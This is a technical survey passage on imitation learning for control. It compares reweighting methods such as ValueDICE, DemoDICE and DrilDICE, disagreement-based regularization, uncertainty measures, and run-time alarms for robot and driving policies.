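PointMaze shows the mechanism most clearly. At one turn, momentum carried CMIL's policy into the wall, and CMIL's data contained few examples of how to correct this. RECON collected more transitions just beside the expert's path and fewer far from it. Removing G and rewarding uncertainty alone lowered performance later in training, most clearly on Walker Run and PointMaze. Exploration therefore has to target useful states to have this effect.

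RECON's model also predicted the expert's trajectories more accurately than CMIL's on six tasks, with 7 to 38 percent lower error over 15 steps. On Hammer and U-Maze, the two models' errors were almost the same.

The size of the benefit is less certain than the table suggests. RECON's policy closed the faucet more often with delayed actions than without, and both methods did better on Hammer with the delay. A delay is unlikely to help, so these differences are probably chance variation between a few seeds. In tests with sudden pushes and changed physics, RECON did worse than CMIL on Drawer Open and Hammer. The estimate of recoverability also comes from the same model whose errors the explorer is meant to find. Chen and colleagues report that the estimate correlates strongly with real recoveries, but they list its reliability far from the data as something to improve.

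RECON identifies a problem, but its solution doesn't help a team that can't run its policy. The explorer spends 30 percent of each real run seeking out states where the model's predictions are uncertain, which may be unacceptable on a public road. With a fixed dataset, the model can learn only the recoveries that the recordings support.

The choice of supplementary data then matters more than the amount. RECON's results suggest giving priority to runs that leave the expert's path slightly and come back, even if a trainee or an old controller produced them. A million transitions from a policy that never comes near the path could help less. If the machine is still available, a team could also ask a trainee to push it slightly off course and bring it back, which requires real trials but no expert. These suggestions are inferences from RECON's online results, and Chen and colleagues didn't test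 them on fixed data.

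## Reweighting the data without a dynamics model

MILO uses supplementary data to learn the effects of actions. A team can also skip the dynamics model and clone the recorded actions directly, giving some examples more weight than others. Reweighting can't add an action that nobody recorded, so it helps only if the right actions are in the data but have too little influence on the policy.

### Weights that depend on the policy

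Importance weighting is the classic statistical correction for covariate shift. It multiplies the loss on each training example by the density ratio between use and training. For a cloned policy, the corrected loss is

Σ [ d_π(s) / d_πᴱ(s) ] · ℓ(π(s), a), summed over the recorded pairs

Suppose an expert drives in the middle of the lane 95 percent of the time and near its edge the other 5 percent. An engineer has to choose between two policies.

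| Policy | Error in the middle | Error near the edge | Average on the expert's states | Average with 30% of the time near the edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 10% | 1.45% | 3.7% |
| B | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Ordinary cloning picks policy A. If A drifts and spends 30 percent of its time near the edge, the weights are 0.74 for the middle and 6 for the edge, and the weighted loss favors policy B. But B may spend only 10 percent of its time near the edge, so the weights computed for A are wrong for B. The problem is circular because computing the weights requires the policy they are used to train.

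Weights matter here only because neither policy is good everywhere. A policy without errors in either place would win under any weights.

Spencer and colleagues use a simulator to resolve this circular dependence. The simplest version of their method, ALICE (Aggregate Losses to Imitate Cached Experts), builds the policy one time step at a time, as OVI does. To train the policy for step t, the engineer runs the policies for the earlier steps in the simulator, weights the demonstrations by comparing the states reached at step t with the expert's recorded states at that step, and trains on the weighted demonstrations. To train one policy for all steps, the engineer works in rounds, as in DAgger, each time running the current policy in the simulator, computing new weights, adding the weighted losses to the earlier ones and retraining. Both versions take all their labels from the stored demonstrations.

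Let ε now be the policy's weighted error on the demonstrations, and ξ the average error of the estimated density ratios. The guarantee is

J(π̂) ≤ J(πᴱ) + Tu(ε + ξ)

where u is again the most that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over. (As printed, the theorem limits the average signed error of the ratios, in which over- and underestimates cancel. The argument needs their absolute size.) In the earlier example with T = 100, u = 2 and C = 5, the bound for cloning was 1. A policy with a weighted error of 0.001 has a bound of 0.2 if the weights are exact, but a ratio error of 0.004 raises it to 1 again. The gain also depends on the policy class. Weighting tells the training which errors matter, but it can't reach a weighted error of 0.001 if no policy in the class does.

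Large weights also make the weighted average noisier. If 100 of 10,000 examples have a weight of 50 and the rest have 0.5, the average is about as noisy as an unweighted average of 390 examples. This number, the effective sample size, is (Σw)²/Σw². To limit extreme weights, Spencer's group often raises the estimated ratios to a power between 0 and 1, chosen by validation. A power of ½ would raise the effective sample size in this example to about 6,000, but it would correct less of the shift.

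ALICE needs an accurate simulator, an expert who sometimes visits every state the policy will reach, and mistakes that the expert could easily undo. A variant that matches the expert's next states instead of the expert's actions doesn't need the expert to visit all those states, but it does need some policy to be able to return to the expert's distribution of states in a single step. That is impossible after a robot drops a cup, for example. The paper doesn't demonstrate any practical gain from ALICE, because behavior cloning left almost no room for improvement on the test tasks.

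### Matching distributions from recorded transitions

Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019), in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, derive an objective that needs no simulator. Their method, ValueDICE, compares how often the policy and the expert visit each state and take each action there. Let

d^π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

be this distribution for policy π, where the discount factor γ is a number below 1 that makes later steps count less. Let d^E be the same distribution for the expert. The aim is to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(d^π ‖ d^E). Computing it directly requires samples from d^π, and therefore runs of the policy.

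ValueDICE removes that requirement in three steps:

1. Rewrite the divergence with an auxiliary function x. A standard identity gives −D(d^π ‖ d^E) = min over x of { log E_expert[ e^x(s,a) ] − E_policy[ x(s, a) ] }. The best x is the logarithm of d^π/d^E, up to a constant.
2. Replace x(s, a) by ν(s, a) − γE[ν(s′, a′)], where ν is a new function to learn, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy would take there.
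3. Simplify the average over the policy's runs. Along a run it equals (1 − γ)(ν₀ − γν₁ + γν₁ − γ²ν₂ + …), where νₜ is the value at step t. Everything cancels except (1 − γ)ν₀.

The result is

max over π, min over ν of { log E_expert[ exp(ν(s, a) − γE[ν(s′, a′)]) ] − (1 − γ) · E[ ν(s₀, a₀) ] }

The first average uses recorded expert transitions, and the second uses starting states s₀ with the policy's own action a₀. The policy affects these averages only through the actions a₀ and a′, which a program can compute without running the policy in the environment. Once ν has converged, ν(s, a) is the discounted sum of future log ratios of d^π to d^E, so choosing actions with a low ν steers the policy toward behavior the expert shows more often.

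ValueDICE takes the logarithm of an average, which biases gradients computed from small batches, though Kostrikov and colleagues found little effect on performance. They also mix in the learner's own experience, with a weight of 0.1, so that ν is trained on states outside the demonstrations and the policy can learn to return to demonstrated ones. Collecting that experience requires real trials, but in a test without them, ValueDICE still outperformed cloning from a single demonstration.

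### Whether expert data alone can beat cloning

This last result seems to conflict with the lower bound of Rajaraman and colleagues, under which no algorithm can substantially beat cloning in the worst case. Li, Xu and colleagues (2022) examine this apparent conflict in *Rethinking ValueDice*. Without extra data, the objective evaluates the policy only in states from the expert's runs, so it gives no guidance about other states. They prove that for a finite set of states and γ = 0, the cloned policy is among the optimal solutions of ValueDICE, but they couldn't extend the proof to γ > 0. For a related method that minimizes the summed absolute differences between the two distributions, they show that the cloned policy is the only optimum when there is one demonstration and a fixed horizon.

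Based on their experiments, Li and colleagues attribute ValueDICE's advantage to regularization, which limits overfitting to a few examples. Cloning with weight decay, a penalty on large network weights, nearly matched the expert from one expert run. Regularization may not be the whole explanation, because Kostrikov and colleagues say they regularized ValueDICE and cloning the same way. Li and colleagues also used a clone that outputs one definite action, after finding that learning the spread of the actions with shared layers hurt cloning.

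ValueDICE failed when the researchers kept only scattered steps of the expert's run, probably because its objective links each state to the next, and these links break when the next state has no recorded action. Chang and colleagues gave the methods isolated expert pairs, so MILO's advantage over ValueDICE is less impressive than it looks.

A second, narrower critique concerns EDM, a method proposed in *Strictly Batch Imitation Learning by Energy-based Distribution Matching* (2020) that adds a term to the cloning loss meant to match the expert's state distribution. In *A Critique of Strictly Batch Imitation Learning*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) point out that EDM computes its state distribution from the policy network's scores alone, without using the environment's dynamics. Adding the same number to all action scores in a state leaves the policy unchanged but changes this supposed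 state distribution. They also construct a two-state task in which the extra term pushes the policy away from the expert's even when the two already match. Cloning would recover the expert's policy on this task with enough data.

In a blog post replying to the critique, EDM's creators acknowledged the problem with their notation. The critique shows that one method's correction can be unrelated to the real shift, but it doesn't prove that every method limited to expert data must perform worse than cloning.

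Later papers report gains. Sun, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *SoftDICE for Imitation Learning*, claim to recover the expert from one demonstration without further samples, though regularized cloning nearly does that too. *Markov Balance Satisfaction Improves Performance in Strictly Batch Offline Imitation Learning* (2024) adds a condition on the recorded transitions to the cloning loss. It reports results as good as or much better than those of earlier methods on simulated control tasks, but gives no bound on how much data the method needs. These results are consistent with the theory, since an algorithm that no other can beat in the worst case can still do worse than others on particular tasks. But these methods don't provide the missing recoveries. In the pair of linear systems from earlier, x is 0 in every expert transition, so no choice of weights makes the two recordings differ.

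### Finding good actions in supplementary data

Supplementary data change this, because they can contain both mistakes and corrections. *DemoDICE*, a method from 2022, assumes a small set of expert demonstrations and a larger set of runs of unknown quality. Let d^U be the distribution of all these data together. The method looks for a distribution d that minimizes

D(d ‖ d^E) + α · D(d ‖ d^U)

The first term keeps d close to the expert. The second, with weight α, keeps it close to the available data. The distribution must also satisfy a flow condition, meaning that a policy can visit a state only as often as it starts there or arrives from other states:

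Σₐ d(s, a) = (1 − γ)p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s̄, ā) · d(s̄, ā)

where p₀ is the distribution of starting states, P gives the probability of reaching s from state s̄ with action ā, and the sum on the right runs over all such pairs. Without this condition, d could consist of desirable states that no policy can reach.

The solution gives each recorded transition a weight proportional to

exp( [ log(d^E(s, a)/d^U(s, a)) + γE[ν(s′)] − ν(s) ] / (1 + α) )

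A classifier that distinguishes expert pairs from the rest supplies the first ratio. Enforcing the flow condition gives the function ν, which measures how well a state leads back to expert-like behavior. The policy then learns by weighted behavior cloning.

This can favor a recovery that the expert never demonstrated. Suppose a car is off the expert's path, and the data contain one trainee who steered back and another who didn't. The classifier rates both actions as equally unlike the expert's. If γ = 0.9, ν is 0 on the expert's path and −5 off it, and α is close to 0, then steering back counts about 90 times (e^4.5) as much as the other action.

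SMODICE, from *Versatile Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples via Regularized State-Occupancy Matching* (2022), compares only states, so the expert's actions needn't be on record. It minimizes

E over d^π of [ log(d^U(s)/d^E(s)) ] + D_f(d^π(s, a) ‖ d^U(s, a))

where d^U(s) and d^E(s) are state distributions and D_f measures how far the policy's behavior departs from the supplementary data. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence as D_f, this is an upper limit on the divergence between the policy's and the expert's state distributions. SMODICE first trains its value function and then the policy, which avoids the back-and-forth training of ValueDICE.

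Staying close to the supplementary data hurts the policy when those data are poor. If the expert in a one-step task brakes 99 percent of the time but braking makes up only 1 percent of the combined data, DemoDICE's objective with α = 1 makes the policy brake only half the time. With α = 0.1, the policy brakes about 98 percent of the time. *Offline Imitation Learning with Suboptimal Demonstrations via Relaxed Distribution Matching* criticizes this penalty as too conservative and proposes a looser one.

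Even with a looser penalty, reweighting can only select good actions if the data contain them. Qu, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Imitation from Observations with Trajectory-Level Generative Embeddings*, note that density ratios become unreliable when the supplementary data barely cover the expert's behavior. *Revisiting Distribution Correction Estimation for Offline Imitation Learning with Suboptimal Dataset* (2026) says that existing methods of this kind either assume strict coverage or limit performance with an extra penalty.

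A simpler approach is to weight each example by a classifier's output, without a value function. In *Discriminator-Weighted Offline Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2022) do this for data with a large share of poor behavior. But selecting examples by how closely they resemble the expert's state-action pairs can discard the trainee's recovery in the driving example. In *How to Leverage Diverse Demonstrations in Offline Imitation Learning*, Yue, Liu and colleagues (2024) therefore select actions by the states they lead to.

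### Recordings with the wrong mix of states

Distribution matching assumes that the demonstrations show how often the expert visits each state. This assumption can be wrong even if every recorded action is correct, for example when a sensor breaks every summer or a team keeps only short segments of long runs. *Deterministic and Discriminative Imitation (D2-Imitation)* (2021) reports that ValueDICE is sensitive to which demonstrations it receives and sometimes fails to learn the expert's policy.

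Seo et al. (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction*, developed DrilDICE for such recordings. The paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, although one copy carries a 2026 date. The method trains the policy against the worst plausible mix of states:

min over π, max over d of { E_d[ ℓ(π(s), πᴱ(s)) ] − α · D_f(d ‖ d^D) }

Here d^D is the distribution of the recordings, D_f measures how far d departs from it, and d must satisfy the same flow condition as before. The inner maximum gives more weight to states where the policy errs and to states that lead to them. Without the flow condition and the penalty, it could put all the weight on the worst state.

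DrilDICE doesn't solve the central problem of a policy that leaves the expert's states, because all recorded actions are the expert's and reweighting can't add others. If the expert is deterministic and the flow condition holds exactly, the only possible distribution is the expert's own. In theory, then, DrilDICE restores the mix of states that a complete recording would have had. In practice the condition holds only approximately, so the choice of the worst case still matters.

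A test in a small grid world with four rooms fits this reading. Seo and colleagues raised one room's share of the data from 8.9 to 40 percent. On a scale where the expert scores 100, the clone scored 88.5 and DrilDICE 95.0. On the worst quarter of runs, they scored 55 and 80. A version that seeks the best case instead of the worst nearly matched DrilDICE, with 94.2 overall. On simulated robots, where the flow condition is harder to enforce, this version did far worse.

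The robot tests included recordings concentrated on one part of each run. The table shows scores averaged over five repetitions. DemoDICE received no supplementary data here.

| Task | Part of the run recorded most | Cloning | DemoDICE | DrilDICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Early | 31.0 | 25.7 | 45.6 |
| Hopper | Middle | 27.7 | 38.7 | 25.6 |
| Hopper | Late | 26.8 | 23.0 | 34.7 |
| Walker2d | Early | 61.5 | 52.0 | 84.3 |
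| Walker2d | Middle | 6.7 | 7.4 | 52.6 |
| Walker2d | Late | 8.1 | 7.4 | 48.2 |
| HalfCheetah | Early | 72.7 | 74.2 | 77.1 |
| HalfCheetah | Middle | 2.0 | 2.9 | 5.5 |
| HalfCheetah | Late | 2.4 | 4.6 | 5.7 |

The gains on Walker2d are large. On HalfCheetah, every method fails when the early steps are scarce, probably because the robot never gets up to speed. In another test, the researchers changed the proportions of different states or actions. DrilDICE had the best average in 17 of the 18 settings in their table, though they report 14 of 15 in the text.

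A team that knows how its recordings became unbalanced may not need DrilDICE. If a camera recorded one room at four times the normal rate, giving those examples a quarter of the weight corrects the imbalance.

### Separate experts for safety and performance

Sometimes no single expert shows everything the policy should do. Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026), in *DexDICE*, use one set of demonstrations that is safe but possibly slow, another that performs well but may be unsafe, and a larger unlabeled set that supplies transitions. With d^P for the high-performing expert and d^S for the safe one, the objective is

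min over d of D(d ‖ d^P), subject to d(s, a) = 0 wherever d^S(s, a) = 0

and to the flow condition. Suppose safe drivers usually take a detour but sometimes use a short road, and fast drivers always use the short road. A penalty for departing from the safe data would favor the detour. DexDICE's constraint permits the short road every time, because safe drivers have used it.

The paper proves that a policy avoids unsafe regions with high probability if it meets the constraint exactly. A real system must estimate from finite data which actions the safe expert would take, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it. The two experts' behavior must also overlap enough for some policy to stay within both. The paper reports substantially better results than its baselines, including on a mobile robot that learned from human remote control.

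### Choosing between weights and a model

Reweighting is preferable when the supplementary data already contain good actions and the dynamics are hard to predict, as with contact between objects or other drivers' reactions. It learns from recorded transitions instead of running the policy for many steps inside a model, where prediction errors can build up.

A dynamics model is preferable when the data show what actions do but not which action is right. In the earlier linear system, one transition from an inactive trainee was enough to fit a model and compute the correction. Weighted cloning can only copy the trainee's inaction at that point, and would need another run in which someone made the correction.

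Before training the policy, a team can check this by computing the effective sample size and having someone who knows the task look at the supplementary transitions with the highest weights. If these include sensible recoveries, reweighting is worth comparing with cloning with weight decay. If nearly all the weight falls on the original demonstrations, the supplementary data add little.

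## Choosing the uncertainty measure and guarding the policy at run time

MPUR and MILO both rely on an uncertainty measure that should rise where the recordings no longer support the dynamics model's predictions. An engineer can also compute such a measure while the finished policy runs and use it as an alarm. Both uses fail if the measure stays low where the predictions are wrong.

### Missing data and real randomness

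MPUR's penalty leaves out the ordinary unpredictability of traffic, and other penalties should also leave out randomness that would remain even with unlimited data. This randomness is called aleatoric uncertainty, and uncertainty that comes from too little data is called epistemic uncertainty.

An uncertainty penalty should use the disagreement between the models' average predictions rather than the total spread of their predictions. Suppose five models predict the speed of the car ahead one second from now. At a busy merge with plenty of data, every model predicts 10 or 20 meters per second with equal probability. On an unfamiliar ramp, each model predicts a single speed, and the five speeds are 8, 12, 15, 18 and 22. The overall standard deviation is about 5 in both places, so a penalty on it would keep the policy away from both, although more data would not make the merge any more predictable.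 The standard deviation of the models' averages is zero at the merge and 4.8 on the ramp, so a penalty on it would apply only to the ramp. *Model-Predictive Policy Learning with Uncertainty Regularization for Driving in Dense Traffic* uses a dropout penalty that estimates this disagreement from a single random vector per prediction, which makes the estimate noisy.

A team can tell the two parts apart by training the models on half of the data and then on all of it. Disagreement caused by missing data should shrink, while the spread within each model should stay about the same.

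### Five measures

| Measure | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout variance | One network, run several times per prediction | Errors that all masks share |
| Disagreement in an ensemble of dynamics models | Several networks to train and run | Errors that all the networks share |
| Density estimate | A separate model of how common each state and action is | Wrong predictions in common states |
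| Distance to the nearest training state | No further training, but the program has to store and search the data | Small differences with large effects, such as contact |
| Disagreement among cloned policies | Several policies, but no dynamics model | States where all the policies choose the same wrong action |

Dropout can substitute for an ensemble and takes less compute. *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (2021) uses it instead of separately trained policies because earlier work found the two comparable.

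Density and distance measure how familiar a state is, which is only indirectly related to prediction error. Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Lyapunov Density Models* that a model can be inaccurate even on inputs that resemble its training data. Distance also depends on how the program represents a state. A shadow can change thousands of pixels in a camera image, while a gripper missing its object can change only a few. *Latent Policy Barrier* (Sun and Song, 2025) therefore measures distance between the features that the policy's image encoder extracts.

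### When every model makes the same mistake

Suppose a gripper moves along a rail towards a wall at the 10-centimeter mark. From position p, command a moves it to p + a, unless the wall stops it at 10. The recordings cover positions from 0 to 9. Five models, trained from different random initial weights on different samples of the data, all learn to predict the next position as p′ = p + ka, with k between 0.998 and 1.002.

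| | p = 5, a = 1 | p = 9.6, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted next position | 5.998 to 6.002 | 10.598 to 10.602 |
| True next position | 6 | 10 |
| Largest disagreement | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Error of the average prediction | 0 | 0.6 |
| Distance to the nearest recorded position | 0 | 0.6 |

Near the wall, the models' error is 150 times their disagreement, which is no larger than in the middle of the data. A policy trained in these models could learn to reach for an object behind the wall without extra penalty. The models agree because they have the same form and were fitted to nearly the same data, and nothing in training makes them differ outside that data, so adding more models of this form would not help.

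Distance to the nearest recorded position does reveal the problem here, but it would also be 0.6 if there were no wall and the predictions were right. A penalty on distance therefore discourages some good actions too. Combining the two measures catches more errors but makes the policy more cautious. A single recorded push against the wall would help more, if the models can represent a sudden stop.

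A team can test any of these measures against real prediction error:

1. Hold out a whole part of the data, such as the fastest runs or one operator's runs, so that it is unfamiliar to the models.
2. Train the models and the uncertainty measure on the rest.
3. Compute the uncertainty and the true prediction error for every held-out transition.
4. Find the largest errors among the transitions with low uncertainty.

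Holding out random transitions would be too easy a test because nearly identical ones remain in the training data. Step 4 matters more than a high overall correlation because policy training steers the policy toward cases where the uncertainty is low and the prediction is too optimistic. For cloned policies, the team can replace prediction error with the difference between the policy's action and the expert's recorded action.

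Even this test cannot reveal the wall in the example, however the team splits the data, because no recorded transition touches it. If the team holds out positions from 7 to 9, the models predict them almost perfectly and their disagreement is rightly low.

### Disagreement among cloned policies

Brantley, Sun and Henaff (2020), in *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning*, introduced DRIL, which needs no dynamics model:

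1. Draw several random samples of the demonstrations, with replacement, and clone one policy from each.
2. Let the learner act. The cost of action a in state s is the variance of the probabilities that the m cloned policies give it, Var(π₁(a | s), …, π_m(a | s)).
3. Alternate between reinforcement learning updates that lower this cost and ordinary cloning updates on the demonstrations.

The method requires no expert queries, but step 2 requires real trials or a simulator. In the practical version, the cost is −1 if the variance is at or below a threshold and +1 otherwise. The threshold is a high quantile of the variances on the demonstrations.

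The formula compares probabilities instead of sampled actions, so it can tolerate an inconsistent expert. If the expert passes an obstacle on the left half of the time and every cloned policy has learned this, the variance is zero.

The cloning updates are necessary because low disagreement doesn't mean an action is good. Brantley and colleagues give an example in which the demonstrator takes a wrong action in one state 10 percent of the time. With enough data, the cloned policies agree on how likely each action is in that state. Under the disagreement cost alone, a policy that always makes the mistake would do as well as one that never does.

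Their guarantee for discrete actions is

J(π̂) ≤ J(πᴱ) + 3uκεT

where u is again the most that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over, and ε is how far training may fall short of the lowest achievable loss. To define κ, choose any set U of states. Let α be the largest ratio d_π(s)/d_πᴱ(s) that any candidate policy reaches inside U, and β the smallest variance of any action outside U. κ is the lowest value of α/β over all choices of U. In the task that Ross and Bagnell used to show that the T² bound is tight, α is at most 1 and β is about 1/12, so κ is about 12. With u = 2, the bound is then 72εT, which is lower than T²ε for runs of more than 72 steps.

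That value of β depends on the example's assumption that the cloned policies choose at random in any state without data, which makes them certain to disagree. Neural networks may instead extrapolate in the same way. If they agree completely on some action in a state outside U, β is zero. Moving that state into U doesn't help if the expert never visits it but the learner can, because α is then infinite.

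On six Atari games, DRIL outperformed cloning in most cases, often by a wide margin. On six simulated control tasks, cloning was already strong, and DRIL clearly improved on it only for Walker2D with five or fewer demonstrations.

Results for DRIL were less favorable in a later test. In *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies*, Petrazzini and Antonelo (2026) applied it to CarRacing, a game in which the policy steers from images and an average score above 900 counts as solving the task. They used two experts, one whose actions often exceeded the permitted range and had to be clipped, and one whose actions always stayed inside it. They also tried two kinds of learner that differed in the same way. Each row of the table shows average scores over 100 races for cloning and for DRIL, each with the kind of learner that worked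 better for it.

| Demonstrations | Cloning | DRIL at its peak | Same DRIL run at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run, clipped actions | 216 | 348 | 143 |
| 20 runs, clipped actions | 758 | 802 | 218 |
| 1 run, bounded actions | 161 | 341 | 184 |
| 20 runs, bounded actions | 794 | 738 | 267 |

Petrazzini and Antonelo picked the peak in training by the game's score, which a team without a reward function doesn't have. A team that trained to the end would have done worse than with cloning in three of the four settings. The results come from one training run per setting, but scores fell late in training for both kinds of learner.

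For the learner with bounded actions, disagreement often stayed below the threshold even when the car was driving badly or had left the track. The reward was therefore almost always +1 and gave training little guidance. Larger ensembles and wider networks did not stop the decline.

This looks like the gripper example, but the formula for continuous actions may be part of the cause. Petrazzini and Antonelo compute the uncertainty as aᵀΣa, where a is the action and Σ is the covariance of the cloned policies' outputs. If the outputs for steering and speed each have a variance of 0.04 and are uncorrelated, the action (1, 1) has an uncertainty of 0.08, while (0.1, 0.1) has an uncertainty of 0.0008 in the same state. An action of zero always has zero uncertainty, however much the policies disagree. Summing the variances of the outputs would avoid this dependence on the size of the action.

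The sign of the reward also matters if a run can end early. Suppose the only reward is minus the uncertainty, which is 0.1 at every step. Completing 100 steps then gives a total reward of −10, while crashing after five gives −0.5. *Continuous Mean-Zero Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning (CMZ-DRIL)* (2024) reduces the incentive to crash by subtracting a running average of the reward, so the reward is positive when uncertainty is lower than it has recently been.

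### Setting the penalty weight and rollout length

The right weight λ for the uncertainty penalty lies between two limits. For example, suppose a policy has three options and training minimizes predicted cost plus λ times uncertainty.

| Option | Predicted cost | True cost | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's action, rare in the data | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Commonest action | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
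| Action that exploits a model error | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The policy chooses as the expert would only when the weight λ is between 0.13 and 1. Below that range it exploits the model, and above it the policy copies the most common action. If the uncertainty of the exploiting action were 0.5 instead of 2, no weight would work, so a team that can't find a good weight should suspect the uncertainty measure.

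Kang and colleagues observed both failures in a simulated one-legged robot called a hopper. Their controller plans a few steps ahead in a learned model, executes the first action and plans again, using only states and actions above a familiarity threshold. When the threshold was too low, the controller exploited errors in the model and the hopper fell over. When it was too high, the hopper stayed in familiar states by standing still and made no progress. An intermediate threshold let it hop to the target.

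Some signs of a badly chosen weight are visible before any trial. If the weight is too small, the policy's predicted cost is much lower than that of the recorded expert runs, and the uncertainty along its imagined runs is above the range for held-out expert runs. If the weight is too large, the uncertainty is well below that range, the actions hardly vary, and the policy fails to reproduce rare but necessary actions such as hard braking. A reasonable starting point is the smallest weight that brings the policy's uncertainty into the expert's range. The team can also score the policy in a second dynamics model with a different structure, which may not contain the error the policy exploits. Neither check reveals an error that all the models share.

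Rollout length is the number of steps the policy acts in the model before training starts again from a recorded state. Rollouts should be long enough to reveal slow drift but short enough to limit accumulated model error. Suppose the model adds an error of 0.001 at each step and existing errors grow by 20 percent per step, so that the total error is 0.026 after 10 steps, 0.19 after 20 and 1.2 after 30. If an error of 0.2 is enough to confuse a safe position with an unsafe one, rollouts should stop at about 20 steps. A team can measure how error grows in its own model by starting from held-out states, feeding in the recorded actions and comparing the predicted states with the recorded ones. This test underestimates the error, because the trained policy will reach less familiar states than the recordings contain.

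Tuning without trials is still partly guesswork, and published results can hide this. Kang and colleagues compare methods using the best limit for each, which they found by running the controller. They also report performance summed over a range of limits, which is more relevant to someone who has to choose a limit in advance.

### Raising an alarm

At run time, the program computes the uncertainty at every step and raises an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. A threshold set for single steps causes too many false alarms. If the threshold is the 98th percentile of the expert's values, as in the CarRacing study, 2 percent of normal steps exceed it. If these steps were independent, 87 percent of normal 100-step runs would contain at least one alarm. Uncertainty values are usually correlated over time, which lowers this figure, but rarely enough to make it acceptable.

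It's better to set the alarm threshold using the highest uncertainty value in each run. If a team sets it at the highest value across 19 successful runs that played no part in training, a new successful run under the same conditions has at most a 1 in 20 chance of a false alarm. With 99 runs, the chance is at most 1 in 100. These runs should come from the policy itself if possible, because a policy can deviate harmlessly from the expert.

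The miss rate is harder to measure because it requires failures, which expert recordings rarely contain. Even if the alarm catches all of 40 observed failures, the true miss rate could still be about 7 percent. An alarm should count as a catch only if it leaves enough time to act. An alarm's usefulness also depends on how often runs fail. Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs fail, and the alarm misses 20 percent of failures and goes off in 5 percent of good runs. It then goes off 125 times, and 45 of these alarms are false.

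The test of HG-DAgger's warning threshold was encouraging, but it gave no false alarm rate or miss rate. Petrazzini and Antonelo also point to recent work on monitoring generative policies, which found that these policies fail in several quite different ways. This supports using more than one indicator.

The simplest responses to an alarm are stopping and handing over control. Stopping is safe for a robot arm on an empty table, but not for a drone in the air or a car in the fast lane. Handing over works only if a person or backup controller can take charge in time.

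### Being able to stay in familiar states

An alarm based only on whether the current state is familiar can come too late. A car approaching a sharp bend at high speed may be in a familiar state, because many recorded drivers were just as fast on the straight. But if it can no longer brake to a speed at which any of them took the bend, it is already certain to reach states outside the data.

The Lyapunov density model of Kang and colleagues accounts for this. Let P(s, a) be the density of a state-action pair in the data. The model assigns to each pair

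G(s, a) = min over all future actions of max over t ≥ 0 of [ −log P(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The inner maximum is the least familiar moment of a run that starts with this pair. The outer minimum is taken over the controller's later actions, which are chosen to keep that moment as familiar as possible. If G(s, a) is at most −log c, some sequence of actions keeps the density at or above c forever. The name comes from Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove that a system can stay near a resting point.

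To compute G, one starts with −log P and repeatedly applies

G(s, a) ← max{ −log P(s, a), min over a′ of G(s′, a′) }

where s′ is the next state. A pair is therefore only as good as the best continuation from it. In practice, neural networks represent both P and G, and the method learns them from recorded transitions without a separate dynamics model.

Planning further ahead with an ordinary density limit doesn't solve the problem. Kang and colleagues construct an example on a number line, illustrated here with specific figures. A controller starts at 0 and earns a reward for each step to the right. The data contain steps left from each position from 0 to −9 and steps right from each position from 0 to 9, all in equal numbers. At −10, the recorded action is always to stay. At 10, it is one of 100 different actions, chosen at random. Each position-action pair makes up 4.5 percent of the data,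 except those at position 10, which make up only 0.045 percent each.

Suppose the limit is 4 percent and the controller plans ten steps ahead with perfect knowledge of the dynamics. Ten steps to the right all meet the limit, so it takes the first one. From position 1 onward, the data contain only steps to the right, and at position 10 no action meets the limit. For any fixed planning length, some dataset causes this failure. A limit on G rules out the first step to the right, so the controller goes left, where it earns less but can stay at −10 indefinitely.

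The guarantee assumes deterministic dynamics and an exact G. It is weaker with learned approximations, and if training discounts later steps, it weakens as the horizon grows. The data must also include behavior that can be sustained. In an unstable system, random actions can make some states common even though no familiar action keeps the system there. Data from a noisy controller that stabilizes the system are much better suited.

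Kang's group used fixed datasets to test the method on the hopper, a simulated moon landing and simulated control of a patient's blood sugar. With each method at its best setting, limiting G worked best on all three tasks. Limiting density or ensemble disagreement worked better than using no limit, which rarely succeeded. The comparison doesn't show whether the ensemble did worse because its members shared errors or because its limit applied only to the planned steps.

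### Steering back

Latent Policy Barrier acts on the alarm instead of stopping the policy. Sun and Song train a diffusion policy on the expert's runs alone, then train a dynamics model on those runs and on runs by earlier versions of the policy saved during training. The dynamics model learns from the extra runs what happens after mistakes, but the policy doesn't learn to copy those mistakes. The method needs real trials or a simulator to collect the extra runs, but no expert queries or success labels.

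At run time, the program computes the squared distance between the features of the current image and those of the nearest expert image. The policy acts normally unless this distance exceeds a threshold, in which case the program changes the last few noise-removal steps. In those steps, the dynamics model predicts the features that a candidate chunk of actions would lead to, and the program uses the gradient of their distance to the nearest expert image to adjust the actions and reduce that distance.

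The table shows success rates on simulated tasks. The first four use a fifth of the available demonstrations.

| Task | Cloning | Cloning with successful policy runs added | CCIL | Latent Policy Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 56% | 65% | 63% | 65% |
| Transport | 68% | 79% | 69% | 85% |
| Tool Hang | 27% | 29% | 14% | 39% |
| Push-T | 51% | 59% | 48% | 65% |
| Libero-10 | 65% | 71% | 61% | 75% |

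Adding successful runs to the cloning data is a simpler alternative that does well on several tasks, but a person or a program has to judge which runs succeeded. CCIL did worse than plain cloning on Tool Hang. This fits the earlier concern about computed recovery labels near contact, although Sun and Song had to make their own adaptation of CCIL for images.

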